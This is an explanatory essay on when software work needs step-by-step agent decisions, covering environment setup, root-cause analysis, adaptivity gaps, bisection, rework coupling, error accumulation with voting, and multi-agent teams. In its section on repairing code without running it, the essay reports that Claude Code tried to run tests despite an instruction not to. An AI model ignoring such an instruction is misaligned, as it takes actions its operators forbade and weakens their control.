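The time people take over a task can be a misleading guide to how much step-by-step searching it needs. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) reports a small experiment that illustrates this. One task was to find a particular fact in a collection of research papers stored in nested folders. The researchers made a harder version by replacing the folder names with random numbers and the file names with meaningless ones such as "final". People needed 53 minutes for this version, up from 24, but OpenAI's o1 model succeeded in 50% of its attempts, up from 34%.

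The researchers had also changed the question, which seems to explain the model's improvement. The original question asked about "the AR report". The model often searched the files for that phrase, found nothing because the report was called the "ARA report", and guessed. The new question said only that the answer was in one of the files, so the model searched more broadly and found the report more often. Some of the gain could also be luck, since there was only one task and about a hundred runs across the two versions. Still, the useless file names, which more than doubled the time people took, did not stop the model, because it could search the text of every file with one command.

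Models also have trouble with recorded state. Kwa and colleagues found that the models of 2024 and early 2025 often assumed they knew how to do a task and looked for information only after failing. One task's instructions included the location of an API's documentation, but even the agents that succeeded usually guessed the commands first and opened the documentation after getting an error. A workflow that put the documentation in the first prompt would have avoided this guesswork.

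### Setting up a project so that it runs

Before anyone can test a program, they have to install compatible versions of the other software it needs. The project's files list much of what to install, but they may be out of date or incomplete, and some conflicts show up only during installation. Arora, Jang and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) point out that benchmarks for coding agents had almost always supplied environments with this software already installed. Their benchmark, *SetupBench*, has 93 tasks that start from a bare Linux system, on which the agent has to install packages, resolve conflicts and prepare databases.

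*Automated Benchmark Generation for Repository-Level Coding Tasks* (2025) provides the clearest evidence that feedback matters here. Its system, SetupAgent, produced a working environment for 44 of 154 repositories, but for only 11 without the component that improves the installation step by step. Restricting what the system could read also reduced its success, though by less. It set up 33 repositories when it could read only the files that control a project's automated builds, and 15 when it could read only text files such as installation guides.

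This fits the account of run-time state. An error about a missing library doesn't exist until someone runs the installer, so even a longer context window couldn't reveal it beforehand. We can't tell from the experiment how much choice the iteration involved. Running the script, showing the model the error, and running the corrected script is a programmed loop much like Aider's. Setup work suits such a loop well because the project's tests provide an easy check and a fresh copy of the machine undoes any damage.

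Other researchers have mostly moved to methods that use feedback. *EnvPilot* (2026) compares its own agent with several earlier systems, among them Repo2Run, which repeatedly builds an environment and runs the tests in it. The paper includes Installamatic as its example of a method that writes an installation script but gets no feedback from the environment to correct it with.

Feedback was far from enough for the systems of early 2025. *EnvBench* (2025) tested three methods, two of them agents, on 994 repositories. The best success rates were 29.47% on repositories for Java and related languages and 6.69% on those for Python. In a later benchmark of complete server-side jobs, the best model finished 63.2% of tasks, and configuring and deploying the software caused more trouble than writing it, according to Neurohive's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 Leads on Comprehensive Backend Benchmark*. Kuang, Li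 and colleagues (2026) observe in *Process-Level Trajectory Evaluation for Environment Configuration in Software Engineering Agents* that benchmarks that record only whether the final build works show little about why agents fail. If an agent reads the error correctly but writes a bad correction, for instance, the fault lies within a single step, and rearranging the steps would not help.

### Finding the cause of a failure in a running system

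Diagnosing the payments export is a small example of what operators of online services call *root-cause analysis*. The symptom often appears far from the cause because one faulty component slows down another, which then returns errors to a third. Researchers have tested models on this work, giving them varying amounts of access to the system.

At the lowest level of access, a model reads only the incident report. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026) finds that current models then tend to invent plausible causes, and attributes most of the errors to sparse context and a lack of outside evidence. In one example, users could not upload files because someone had changed the configuration of a load balancer, which distributes requests among servers. The model correctly named file upload as the affected component, but blamed a generic problem with a "backend service, API, or database". The report described only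 the consequence, so the model had to guess the cause, and rewording the request would hardly have helped.

A second group of tests gives the model recordings of the failure. In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) took 300 recorded faults from two online systems, about half of them from a benchmark called OpenRCA. They converted the recordings into lists of alerts and mapped which components of each system depend on which. In one arrangement, called single-pass, the model received all the alerts and the whole map and answered at once. In the other two, it received the same alerts but had to explore the map with tools. It either chose each query after seeing the last result (ReAct) or wrote a plan and revised it along the way.

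The best model overall, Qwen 3 with 32 billion parameters, could name three suspects per fault. In the smaller system, its list included the right component with the right type of fault 36% of the time in a single pass, 35% with ReAct and 30% with a plan. In the larger system, the figures were 7.4%, 8.8% and 6.1%. The smallest model, Llama 3.2, did much worse as an agent. In the smaller system, its three suspects included the right component 31% of the time in a single pass but only 5% with a plan. One clear benefit of the agents' tools was that some models' explanations more often followed connections that actually existed in the system.

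These agents could not discover anything that the single-pass model lacked, because their tools only gave them piece-by-piece access to a map that the single-pass model received whole. By recording the failure beforehand, the researchers had turned run-time state into recorded state. The result agrees with Jiang and colleagues' finding for source code that choosing what to look at next adds little once everything relevant is in the prompt. It also shows again that more context can hurt, since accuracy usually went up when Riddell and colleagues left out the alerts about calls between components. All six models were open and small enough for a company to run itself, so the low scores are weak evidence about the best current systems.

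*Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) lets models query the system during the diagnosis. Of the eleven models it tested, the best reached a joint accuracy of 0.78 on one application and 0.68 on another. These scores are not comparable with the earlier ones because the faults, models and scoring all differ. The benchmark also checked whether each model had gathered the evidence needed to confirm its answer. In 33.1% of cases on the first application and 29.4% on the second, GPT-5 named the right cause without gathering that evidence. It may have recognised a familiar pattern from partial evidence. Success on an interactive benchmark therefore doesn't prove that the diagnosis required a long investigation, although an engineer would presumably still want confirmation before changing a live payment system.

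A stricter test would have a script run all of an operator's standard queries at the moment of failure and pass every result to a single model call. If that call did as well as an agent, the diagnosis needed only better recording. If the agent did better with the same model and budget, it probably ran useful queries that nobody had thought to put on the list. For the payments export, the engineer could approximate this test with a script that saves the list of locks, the slowest database queries and the network delays whenever a run fails. I expect this would solve a large share of such cases. In the rest, the saved record points to something outside it, such as another team's program, and someone has to decide where to look next.

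### State that changes during the work

A saved record helps explain last night's failure, but it can mislead someone who is about to act. In the formal model, the worker's belief becomes less certain over time even if she does nothing, because the system may have changed state since she last looked. If the engineer checks at 1:50 that no program holds a lock on the payments table, she still can't be sure that the table will be free for the export at 2:00.

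There is little evidence on how models handle this, partly because changing systems make poor benchmarks. *Cloud-OpsBench* notes that in live test systems the evidence of an incident varies from run to run, which makes it hard to compare models fairly. Kwa and colleagues list static environments, which usually change little unless the agent acts on them, as one way their tasks differ from real work.

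Engineers already handle many cases of changing state with programmed loops. The export could check for a lock just before it starts and, if it finds one, retry every minute until a deadline. It could also read from a consistent snapshot, a view of the database as it stood at one moment, which solves the problem as long as the export only needs to read. Neither remedy involves choosing the next step to suit a goal, but both require someone to have foreseen which fact would change. An engineer called in at 3:00, with the bank's deadline at 6:00, has no such rule to follow when the database behaves differently each time she looks. She has to keep checking it because what she sees may change what she should do next.

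## When must experiments be chosen one after another?

Besides watching a running system, the engineer can change something and see what happens, for example by running a copy of the payments export over a deliberately slow network. Each result can change which experiments are worth running next, so a list written on the first morning may include pointless experiments and leave out useful ones. If the export finishes normally on a very slow network, she has no reason to try a moderately slow one. If it fails, she may want to try five other network speeds that weren't on her list.

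A plan is *adaptive* if each test can depend on earlier results, and *non-adaptive* if all tests are fixed at the start. The *adaptivity gap* measures the loss from fixing them. *Approximating the Stochastic Knapsack Problem* (Dean, Goemans and Vondrák, 2008) defines it as the largest ratio, across all instances of the problem, of the best adaptive plan's expected result to the best non-adaptive plan's. When the aim is to use fewer tests, the equivalent measure is how many times more tests the best non-adaptive plan needs than the best adaptive one.

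One of their examples can be restated as a scheduling problem. An engineer has a test server for an hour and wants to finish as many of three jobs as possible. Job A takes 12 or 36 minutes with equal probability, job B always takes 48, and job C takes 24 or 54 with equal probability. If she has to fix the order beforehand, she can finish at most 1.5 jobs on average. If she starts with A and chooses the next job after seeing how long A took, she can raise the average to 1.75. If A takes 12 minutes, she picks B, which exactly fills the hour. If A takes 36, she picks C, which has an even chance of fitting.

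For scheduling problems of this kind, Dean and colleagues prove that the gap is at most four. Other problems have no such limit, so how much a fixed plan loses depends on the structure of the task. *(Near) Optimal Adaptivity Gaps for Stochastic Multi-Value Probing* (2019) notes that the gap is unbounded if the value of a set of results can depend on the set in any way. *Secretary, Prophet, and Stochastic Probing via Big-Decisions-First* (2026) constructs problems in which the gap keeps growing with the number of things one could examine.

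### Finding the first bad commit

Git, a program that tracks changes to code, stores a project's history as a series of *commits*, each recording one set of changes. Suppose a feature worked in an old version but is broken 1,024 commits later. Any of those commits could have broken it. If the feature works in every commit before the one that broke it and fails in every commit from then on, an engineer can test any commit to learn whether the feature broke by that point or later.

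An engineer who tests one commit at a time starts in the middle of the 1,024 candidates. Either result leaves 512, the next test leaves 256, and after ten tests only one is left.

An engineer who has to choose all her tests at the start needs 1,023, one for every commit except the last. If she left out commit 700, and commit 699 worked but commit 701 failed, she couldn't tell whether 700 or 701 caused the failure.

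She can also run several tests at once and check the results before starting the next round. With two rounds, she first tests every 32nd commit, which takes 31 tests and narrows the search to a group of 32. She already knows that the last commit in the group is bad, so the second round takes another 31 tests. With five rounds of three tests, each round leaves a quarter of the candidates.

| Rounds | Tests per round | Total tests | Time, if a test takes an hour and each round runs in parallel |
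|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 10 hours |
| 5 | 3 | 15 | 5 hours |
| 2 | 31 | 62 | 2 hours |
| 1 | 1,023 | 1,023 | 1 hour |

If machines are cheap and the feature is urgent, 62 tests in two hours may well be better than ten tests in ten hours.

This search, which programmers call bisection, has the largest possible gap for ten yes-or-no tests. *Sharp Two-Round Adaptivity and Round Hierarchies for Semantic Regular Expressions* (2026) explains that a decision tree ten tests deep has at most 1,023 points at which it selects a test, so it can never replace a list of more than 1,023 tests. The paper also constructs a problem in which two rounds are enough for nearly the largest possible gap. To see how two rounds can help so much, suppose any of 1,000 servers might have run last night's export. An engineer who first looks up which server ran it and then reads that server's log needs two queries.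 If she had to send all her queries at once, she would have to request all 1,000 logs.

Ghuge, Gupta and Nagarajan (2021), in *The Power of Adaptivity for Stochastic Submodular Cover*, study the trade-off between rounds and tests more generally, for problems such as a doctor identifying a patient's illness with as few tests as possible. With *s* possible answers and *r* rounds, their method needs at most about *s*^(1/*r*) times as many tests as the best fully adaptive plan, ignoring logarithmic factors, and they prove that some problems come close to this limit. The same expression appears in bisection, where 1,024^(1/2) is 32, the number of groups in the two-round search, and 1,024^(1/5) is 4.

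Each round in their method is an ordered list of tests and a rule for when to stop. With 400 possible answers and two rounds, for example, the first round ends when about 20 answers are left. About six rounds did as well as choosing every test separately, both on real data with about 400 possible answers and on synthetic data with 10,000. Using few rounds is useful for faults like the one in the payments export, where each round can mean waiting a week for another failure.

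### Adaptive tests without an agent

The command `git bisect run` automates a bisection using a test script that the user supplies. Git loads the middle commit, runs the script and reads its exit code. Zero means the commit is good, 125 means the script couldn't test it, and any other code up to 127 means it is bad. Git then loads the next commit and repeats this until it has found the first bad one. The script can be a single command such as `make test`. It can also apply a temporary fix to each old version before testing it, or measure the program's speed so that Git finds the commit that made it slow.

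This search is a programmed loop. Which commit it tests after the first depends on earlier results, but no person or model chooses during the search. The complete tree of possible searches has 1,023 decision points, and the rule "test the middle commit" covers them all. A large adaptivity gap is therefore not evidence that a task needs an agent.

The same is true of many less tidy searches. *Greedy Approximation Algorithms for Active Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2021) describes a standard problem in which the worker knows the possible hypotheses and their probabilities, the available tests and their costs, and the result each hypothesis predicts for each test. One greedy rule, which a short program can apply, scores each test by the number of hypotheses its least helpful result would eliminate. If all the hypotheses are equally likely, following the rule costs at most as much as the best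 possible plan multiplied by a factor proportional to the logarithm of the number of hypotheses.

Unreliable tests make such a search slower, but the script's author can still plan every decision in advance. The export fails one run in seven, so it takes 20 clean runs to be reasonably sure that a commit is good. Testing ten commits would then take up to 200 runs, which may be impractical.

### When the cause is not on the list

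All of these methods assume that the true answer is on the list. Suppose the export started failing because another team moved its nightly backup to two in the morning. No commit caused this, so every version now fails, including the ones that used to work. `git bisect run` would still report the first commit after the oldest version as the cause, because it doesn't retest the oldest version, which the user marked as good.

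The engineer's list of three possible causes has the same weakness. Suppose her new log entries from the next failure show no lock, ordinary records and normal network delays. Updating her probabilities can't help her, since that only moves probability among the causes she has already thought of. She should suspect that the list is missing the real cause, because none of the three would lead her to expect these entries.

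The log also shows that the export spent most of its time writing its file to disk. This surprising result suggests new causes, such as a nearly full disk or another program using the disk heavily. The obvious next step is to compare the failure times with the backup schedule. She could have done that in five minutes on the first morning, but she had no reason to before she saw the log.

Under the substitution test, fuller context removes some cases like this. If the log had always recorded disk activity, a single model call might have identified the problem. When nobody has thought of the decisive test, a programmed loop helps only if some part of it can propose new tests. A programmer could write a loop that asks a model for possible causes and the most informative test, runs the test, and sends back the result. The order of those steps is fixed, but the model chooses each test for what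 it would add to the diagnosis, from options that nobody listed. So the task still needs goal-directed choice within one step of the loop, though a person could make that choice instead of the model.

Performance tuning includes both kinds of search. Suppose the export has five settings with four possible values each, which again makes 1,024 candidates. Bisection won't work because the combinations have no natural order that puts slow ones before fast ones, but a program can still try them all or use a standard search method. Rewriting the code to make it faster is more open-ended. Say the export spends 60 minutes reading the database, 30 writing the file and 10 uploading it. If the engineer makes the reading ten times faster, the total falls from 100 minutes to 46, and writing the file now takes up about two thirds of it. She could have predicted that from the first measurements, but she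 might not have predicted that the faster method would use so much memory that writing the file slowed down from 30 minutes to 50. In that case her next experiment should be about the memory problem that her first change caused.

Some machine-learning experiments can also be planned in advance. A script can train a model with twenty different learning rates (a setting that controls how much each training step changes the model) and keep the best. But if the model's error suddenly jumps after six hours of training, the cause could be the learning rate, a batch of damaged data, a mistake in the code or a faulty chip. Each new run may take another six hours, so the researcher has a strong reason to study one result before choosing the next experiment.

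### Repairing code without running it

*To Run or Not to Run* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that being able to run code made surprisingly little difference to coding agents' performance on SWE-bench issues. If experiments are so important, agents should do much worse without them. The study kept each agent the same and changed only how freely it could run the project's code. Earlier comparisons between Agentless and agents couldn't isolate the effect of running code, because Agentless has neither an agent loop nor a way to revise its patches after a test.

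The researchers tested three agents: Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.2, and the open-source OpenCode with a much weaker model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Each agent attempted the first 100 issues of SWE-bench Lite and the first 100 of SWE-bench Verified under five conditions, for a total of 3,000 attempts. In the strictest condition, the prompt told the agent not to run tests, and the researchers left out the project's dependencies. Two others set budgets of one and three test runs. A fourth asked the agent to consider whether each run was worthwhile, and the fifth set no limit. The agents could search and read files in every condition, so the study measures the value of running code, not of an agent loop.

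The table compares the strictest condition with the unrestricted one. The last two columns show how much the agent's use of tokens and time changed when it was not allowed to run code.

| Agent and issues | Solved without running code (%) | Solved with no limit (%) | Tokens | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Lite | 63 | 64 | −56% | −48% |
| Claude Code, Verified | 64 | 67 | −62% | −54% |
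| Codex, Lite | 74 | 73 | −14% | −8% |
| Codex, Verified | 73 | 75 | −1% | 0% |
| OpenCode, Lite | 7 | 6 | −26% | −43% |
| OpenCode, Verified | 13 | 14 | −68% | −67% |

The two commercial agents succeeded an average of 1.25 percentage points more often when they were free to run code, but none of the six differences was statistically significant. Of the 600 pairs of attempts, 547 had the same outcome in both conditions. In 29 pairs only the unrestricted agent succeeded, and in 24 only the restricted one did.

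These numbers don't prove that running code is useless, even on these issues. Each comparison used 100 issues, so the researchers could rule out a difference of more than five points in only one of the six. Claude Code also tried to run tests despite the instruction, about 0.8 times per issue on average, and half of these attempts gave a usable result. When the researchers blocked the test commands on the Verified issues, Claude Code solved 63, compared with 67 without restrictions.

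The records of the attempts help explain why the gap is so small. Claude Code often ran code to reproduce the fault before editing, but only about half of those runs returned anything that pointed to where the fault was. On the issues it solved in both conditions, it edited the right file over 95% of the time in each. With no restrictions, Claude Code changed its code after a test run in 67.5% of attempts, compared with 45.6% for OpenCode and 31.0% for Codex. The commercial agents finished between 54% and 66% of issues with a single edit, whether or not they could run code.

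Many of the tests were also poor experiments, because a wrong patch could pass them and leave the agent no reason to look for a better patch. On issues that the commercial agents failed in both conditions, among cases in which the agent ran tests after editing, its own tests passed at some point in 81% of cases for Claude Code and in all cases for Codex.

OpenCode's weaker model did best with a budget of one test run, solving 14% of the Lite issues and 17% of the Verified ones. With no limit, test output crowded its 65,000-token context window, and it submitted a patch for only 50 of the 100 Lite issues, down from 74 with the one-run budget. Running code did not clearly help with larger repairs either. On the 13 Verified issues whose official fix changed four or more separate places, Claude Code solved six without running code and three with no restrictions. Thirteen issues are far too few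 to show that running code does harm, but they don't support the idea that it matters most on complicated fixes.

SWE-bench issues probably understate the value of experiments, though, because the person who reported the fault has already done the most informative ones. That person ran the program, saw it fail and often wrote down how to reproduce the failure. About half of the Lite issues also name the file to edit. The agent therefore starts with results that the engineer repairing the payments export may need weeks to get.

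Contamination may also have helped the models do without tests. Lin and colleagues argue that recitation can't explain their results, because the patches from the two conditions were identical in only 24% of cases for Claude Code and 1% for Codex, and because Qwen's training data ends before Verified was published. But a model can memorize which file to edit without memorizing the patch, and the fixes in Verified were on GitHub well before the benchmark came out. Lin and colleagues limit their conclusion to this type of repair, and suggest that running code may matter more for some security faults and for performance work that needs profiling (measuring where a program spends its time).

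### Hidden functions, debuggers and research engineering

Models had much more trouble with tasks that consist mainly of experiments. Kwa and colleagues tested models released up to early 2025 and found that two such tasks, "blackbox" and "symbolic regression", were among the hardest for models compared with other tasks that took people about as long. Both tasks require guessing a hidden function while probing it sparingly.

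In an invented example, a worker tries to identify an unknown function by entering numbers. Inputs of 0, 1 and 2 return 0, 1 and 4, so the function appears to square its input. But 3 returns 2 instead of 9. The worker now needs a new kind of hypothesis, perhaps that the function squares the number and returns the remainder after division by 7. A sensible next input is then 7, which should return 0. Before the surprising result, the worker had no particular reason to try 7, and nobody could have given them a complete list of possible functions.

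Kwa and colleagues attribute the models' difficulty to the lack of clear feedback, since the models often couldn't tell whether their solution was right. The tasks don't test that explanation separately, because the worker must also invent hypotheses and choose probes carefully. Giving the model a program that checks its final guess without using up a probe would help separate these causes. If the model then succeeded with the same number of probes, its main problem was the missing check, which scaffolding can supply. If it still wasted probes, it was probably bad at choosing experiments.

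Debugging is a more practical case of the same problem. Yuan, Moss and colleagues (2025) point out in *debug-gym* that most repair systems based on language models rely on a loop like Aider's, which feeds error messages back to the model. That loop works less well in large projects, where error messages can be hard to interpret and some faults don't cause a crash. Their software therefore also gives the model a debugger, which can pause a program at a chosen line, show the values of its variables and move forward one step at a time. Each pause is a small experiment whose results help the model decide where to pause next.

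In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, a short program crashes while calculating the median fare from a table of data because the table has no column named "Price". The error message doesn't list the columns that do exist. With a debugger, the model can pause the program after it has loaded the table and print their names. A script could do the same after every error of this type, so a simple rule is enough for this fault. A wrong total with no error message is harder to diagnose, since the first bad value could have arisen anywhere in the program. Yuan and colleagues describe their results with three simple agents as preliminary and discuss the trouble models had with interactive tools, so *debug-gym* is more useful for studying this question than for answering it.

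The evidence from machine-learning research is also hard to interpret. Kwa and colleagues tested models on seven tasks from RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering problems on which people worked for eight hours. A model passed if it matched the average score of people who had spent seven to nine hours on the task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed 4% of the time, the newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 11%, and the GPT-4 models passed between 0% and 2%. On HCAST, a broader collection of software tasks lasting from one minute to 30 hours, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded 58% of the time. The need for experiments may explain part of this difference, but most HCAST tasks were much shorter and the RE-Bench pass mark was high. All these models are too old to show what current ones can do.

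None of these studies measured an adaptivity gap for a model. Lin and colleagues varied whether an agent could run code, but not when it had to decide what to run. A small change to their design would measure the gap. The same agent would get ten runs per fault and have to request them all at the start, in two batches of five, or one at a time. On a typical SWE-bench issue, the agent might do about equally well under all three conditions. On the payments export, an agent that had to request every run at the start would have to decide to log disk activity before it had any reason to suspect the disk.

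## Do long chains of dependent steps resist division?

Repairing the payments export takes several steps, each dependent on the one before. Adding three engineers would barely speed it up, because they would spend most of their time waiting for each other.

But a chain whose steps can't run in parallel may still be easy to divide. If the engineer knew what each step would receive and what it had to pass on, she could write all the requests at the start, and a script could insert each result into the next request. Agentless runs its ten scripts this way. She can't do this with the export because she doesn't yet know the cause, which would be just as much of a problem in a chain of two steps.

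Upgrading a database through twelve successive versions is a longer chain but much easier to plan. Although each upgrade needs the result of the last, the database's makers publish a script for each one, and a standard check afterward shows whether the data survived. A fixed workflow can do the whole job, and it could do a hundred upgrades the same way.

Coupled tasks are harder to divide than sequential ones because each needs the other's output, so neither can be finished for good before the other starts. Two coupled tasks can be harder to plan than a hundred sequential steps.

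### Coupled tasks and rework

Engineers can find coupled tasks with a *design structure matrix*, a table that lists the same tasks down the side and across the top. Donald Steward introduced the method around 1980 to plan engineering projects, and Steven Eppinger and others later used it to estimate how much work a project team would have to repeat.

Suppose the team wants to make the payments export faster. In the table below, an X means the row's task needs the output of the column's task.

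| Task | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose the layout of a payment record | – | | | |
| 2. Speed up the database reading | X | – | X | |
| 3. Speed up the file writing | X | X | – | |
| 4. Time the whole export | | X | X | – |

If every X were below the diagonal, the team could work down the list and finish each task before starting the next. The X in row 2, column 3 prevents this. Reading and writing share the server's memory, so the best way to do each depends on how much memory the other needs. Swapping the two tasks in the list doesn't help, because that puts another X above the diagonal.

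We can estimate how much work this coupling adds by replacing the Xs with numbers. In this example, the reading task (A) and the writing task (B) would each take one day if done alone. Each day of work on B creates 0.5 days of rework on A, and each day of work on A creates 0.4 days of rework on B. Two engineers start on the same morning. At the end of the first day, A needs another 0.5 days of work and B needs 0.4. Doing that rework creates 0.2 days of further rework on each task, then 0.1 days on A and 0.08 on B, and so on. If *a* and *b* are the total days spent on each task, then *a* = 1 + 0.5*b* and *b* = 1 + 0.4*a*. The solution is 1.875 days for A and 1.75 for B, or 3.625 days of work instead of 2.

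The order of work also affects the total. If one engineer finishes a version of B before anyone starts A, there is no work on A to spoil, and the total falls to 2.75 days. The two engineers working in parallel do more work but finish sooner, after 1.875 days.

In this example the rework shrinks quickly, because every two rounds leave only 0.5 × 0.4, or a fifth, of the previous work. If the two numbers were 1.25 and 0.8, their product would be 1 and the rework would never end. For any number of tasks, rework shrinks toward zero if the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of rework fractions has a magnitude below 1. This magnitude, here about 0.45 (the square root of 0.2), determines how quickly the remaining work grows or shrinks over many rounds. A real team would have trouble estimating these fractions beforehand, and they would probably change during the project.

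A stable interface can remove the coupling. If the team gives reading and writing four gigabytes of memory each, neither task affects the other as long as both stay within the limit. Both rework fractions become zero, and the work takes two days plus the time needed to agree on the limit. Removing the coupling in one direction is enough if the team is willing to do the tasks in order. For example, they could require the writing code to use only the memory that the reading code leaves free. They could then finish A and start B without ever returning to A. Parnas's modules serve a similar purpose, since each hides a decision that would otherwise affect the others.

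But somebody has to know enough to choose a workable interface. If the only fast way to read the database needs six gigabytes, the four-gigabyte limit rules it out, and the engineers may not discover this until they have tried several methods.

Under the substitution test, a loop is often enough to handle coupling by itself. A script could adjust the reading settings, then the writing settings, and repeat until the export stops getting faster. Goal-directed choice is necessary when the result of one task gives a reason to rethink the other, such as by abandoning the reading method, and nobody has listed the alternatives.

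### Small errors over many steps

A chain of simple, well-specified steps can still fail because errors accumulate. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and any mistake ruins the job, a chain of 100 steps succeeds 36.6% of the time. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same calculation to estimate how long a chain a model can complete. If the model completes each step with probability *p*, it can complete about ln(*s*)/ln(*p*) steps with probability *s*. For an even chance of success, this gives 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 steps at 99.9%. An improvement that looks tiny on a single-step test can therefore multiply the number of steps a model can complete.

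The formula assumes that accuracy stays the same throughout the chain. To test this, Sinha and colleagues gave models a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contained a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

All but the two smallest models almost always got the first step right. But when answering without reasoning first, even the best one, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Its accuracy must have fallen as it went along, because a constant accuracy would have to be about 95% per step to produce such a rapid decline, and the model was much more accurate than that on the first step.

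The researchers then edited the record of earlier turns that the model could see. When they corrected every mistake in the record, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, presumably because of the longer prompt. Accuracy fell further as they inserted more mistakes. Larger models had the same problem. Models that reasoned before answering did not become less accurate after seeing their own mistakes, and they could complete many more steps in a single reply. In 2025, GPT-5 completed over 2,100 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet completed 432.

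Much of this decline comes from limits in the scaffolding. A script could send each step in a fresh call containing only the dictionary, the current total and the next word, so that no earlier turns could mislead the model. The script could also do the addition itself.

Voting can prevent most of the ordinary 1% of errors that remain when each step gets a fresh call. Suppose a script sends each step to three separate calls and keeps any answer that at least two of them give. If the calls make errors independently, two or more will be wrong on about 3 steps in 10,000, and the 100-step chain will succeed about 97% of the time. The script needs the third call only when the first two disagree, so it averages just over two calls per step.

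### A million steps without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) applied fresh calls and voting to the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as a spare and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution is a chain of 1,048,575 moves. When earlier researchers asked leading models for the complete list of moves, the models usually succeeded with up to five or six disks, but their success rate fell to zero with more.

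In Meyerson and colleagues' system, MAKER, each call receives the current position of the disks and returns one move and the new position. *LEAD* (2026), which uses the same puzzle, calls this atomic decomposition and points out that errors cannot build up in the prompt because each call starts without the history. MAKER repeats each call until one answer is ahead of every other by a set number of votes. It discards badly formatted answers instead of repairing them, because a model that gets the format wrong may have reasoned badly too. The system completed more than a million steps without an error, using relatively small models that did no extended reasoning.

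The paper also gives a formula for the size of the lead. If a call gives the right answer with probability *p* and otherwise gives the same wrong answer every time, the probability that the right answer is the first to lead by *k* votes is *p*^*k*/(*p*^*k* + (1 − *p*)^*k*). With 99% accuracy and a lead of three votes, about one step in a million goes wrong, so a million-step chain succeeds about 36% of the time. A lead of four votes raises this to 99% and takes an average of about four calls per step. Each extra vote divides the error rate by about 99, so much longer chains need only slightly larger leads.

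Voting lowers accuracy at any step where the model is more likely to choose a particular wrong answer than the right one. If a confusing instruction makes the right answer 40% likely and one wrong answer 60% likely, the majority of three votes is right just 35% of the time. The paper therefore requires steps small enough that no wrong answer is more likely than the right one. It may also be hard to make the votes independent. Sinha and colleagues tried combining parallel answers on their addition task, but this did not match the gains from using a larger model.

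### How a software job differs from the puzzle

Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short program can solve the Towers of Hanoi. They chose the puzzle to test whether models can carry out a very long job, so they assume that someone has already defined the steps. They describe finding a good division automatically as an open problem, and finding one is most of the difficulty in dividing software work.

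The puzzle's state is also unusually easy to hand over. One line of text can give the position of all 20 disks, and no other fact matters to the next move. By contrast, a worker changing the payments export may need to know about the code, the database, the bank's rules and whatever else runs at the same time. Someone has to decide which of these facts to include in each request, and a fact left out of step 3 may turn out to matter at step 40.

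Votes are also harder to count in software than in the puzzle. Each position in the puzzle has a best next move, and MAKER counts two answers as the same only if they match exactly. Two programmers can repair the same fault with different code. Agentless's vote would count the two repairs as different answers, even if both were equally good. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that a model could judge whether two answers mean the same thing, which would introduce a new source of errors.

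A program can instantly check whether a move in the puzzle is legal. Software has similar checks, such as a compiler that rejects badly formed code, but a bad early decision can pass them all. When Agentless picks the wrong file, its later calls may produce valid code in the wrong place, and more votes on those calls won't help.

Software is more forgiving in other ways. The 36.6% figure for a 100-step chain assumes that every mistake is fatal, but programmers correct most of their mistakes. Suppose a test after each step catches nine out of ten mistakes, and the worker can undo the step and try again. With the same 99% accuracy, the chain now succeeds about 90% of the time. Where tests are good and undoing a step is easy, accumulated error is a limit of scaffolding, and a programmed loop of "try, test, undo" can deal with most of it. The tests will still miss some mistakes. If one surfaces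 50 steps later, someone has to work out which earlier step to revisit, and that can require the same kind of open-ended diagnosis as the original failure.

### When several agents share a job

Researchers have also measured how well tasks divide by giving them to teams of agents. These results may not show how well a task divides into tool calls, because each agent usually runs its own loop and its share of the work need not be tool-sized. A job that gains nothing from a team may also still be easy to do as a sequence of bounded calls. The database upgrades are an example.

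*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In *independent* teams, the agents worked separately and a final step joined their answers without checking them. *Centralized* teams had a coordinator that assigned and reviewed the work, *decentralized* teams debated as equals, and *hybrid* teams combined a coordinator with discussion among the agents. All arrangements had the same tools, prompts and total computing budget.

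The revised version of the study covers six benchmarks. The table compares the average scores of the best and worst kinds of team with the single agent's score. The changes are relative, so the 81% gain in the first row means a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%.

| Benchmark | Type of work | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | +81% | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information on the web | +9% | −35% |
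| Workbench | Common office tasks | +6% | −11% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line jobs | +2% | −19% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software repair | −2% | −15% |
| PlanCraft | Making items in the game Minecraft | −39% | −70% |

Kim and colleagues explain the two extremes from records of the runs. In the financial tasks, one agent could study regulation and news while another read company filings and a third assessed the effect on operations. In PlanCraft, a single agent could make a stone wall in three actions, by looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that everyone could already see, so only the third agent did anything necessary. Messages between the agents also used part of the fixed budget.

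This explanation is plausible, but the study's measurements only partly support it. The researchers gave each benchmark a complexity score meant to reflect both its difficulty and how much its steps depend on one another. Finance Agent scored 0.41 and PlanCraft 0.42, so the score can't account for the large difference between them. In the PlanCraft example, the coordinator also divided a very short job poorly. With a larger budget, or permission to leave the whole job to one agent, the team might have lost much less.

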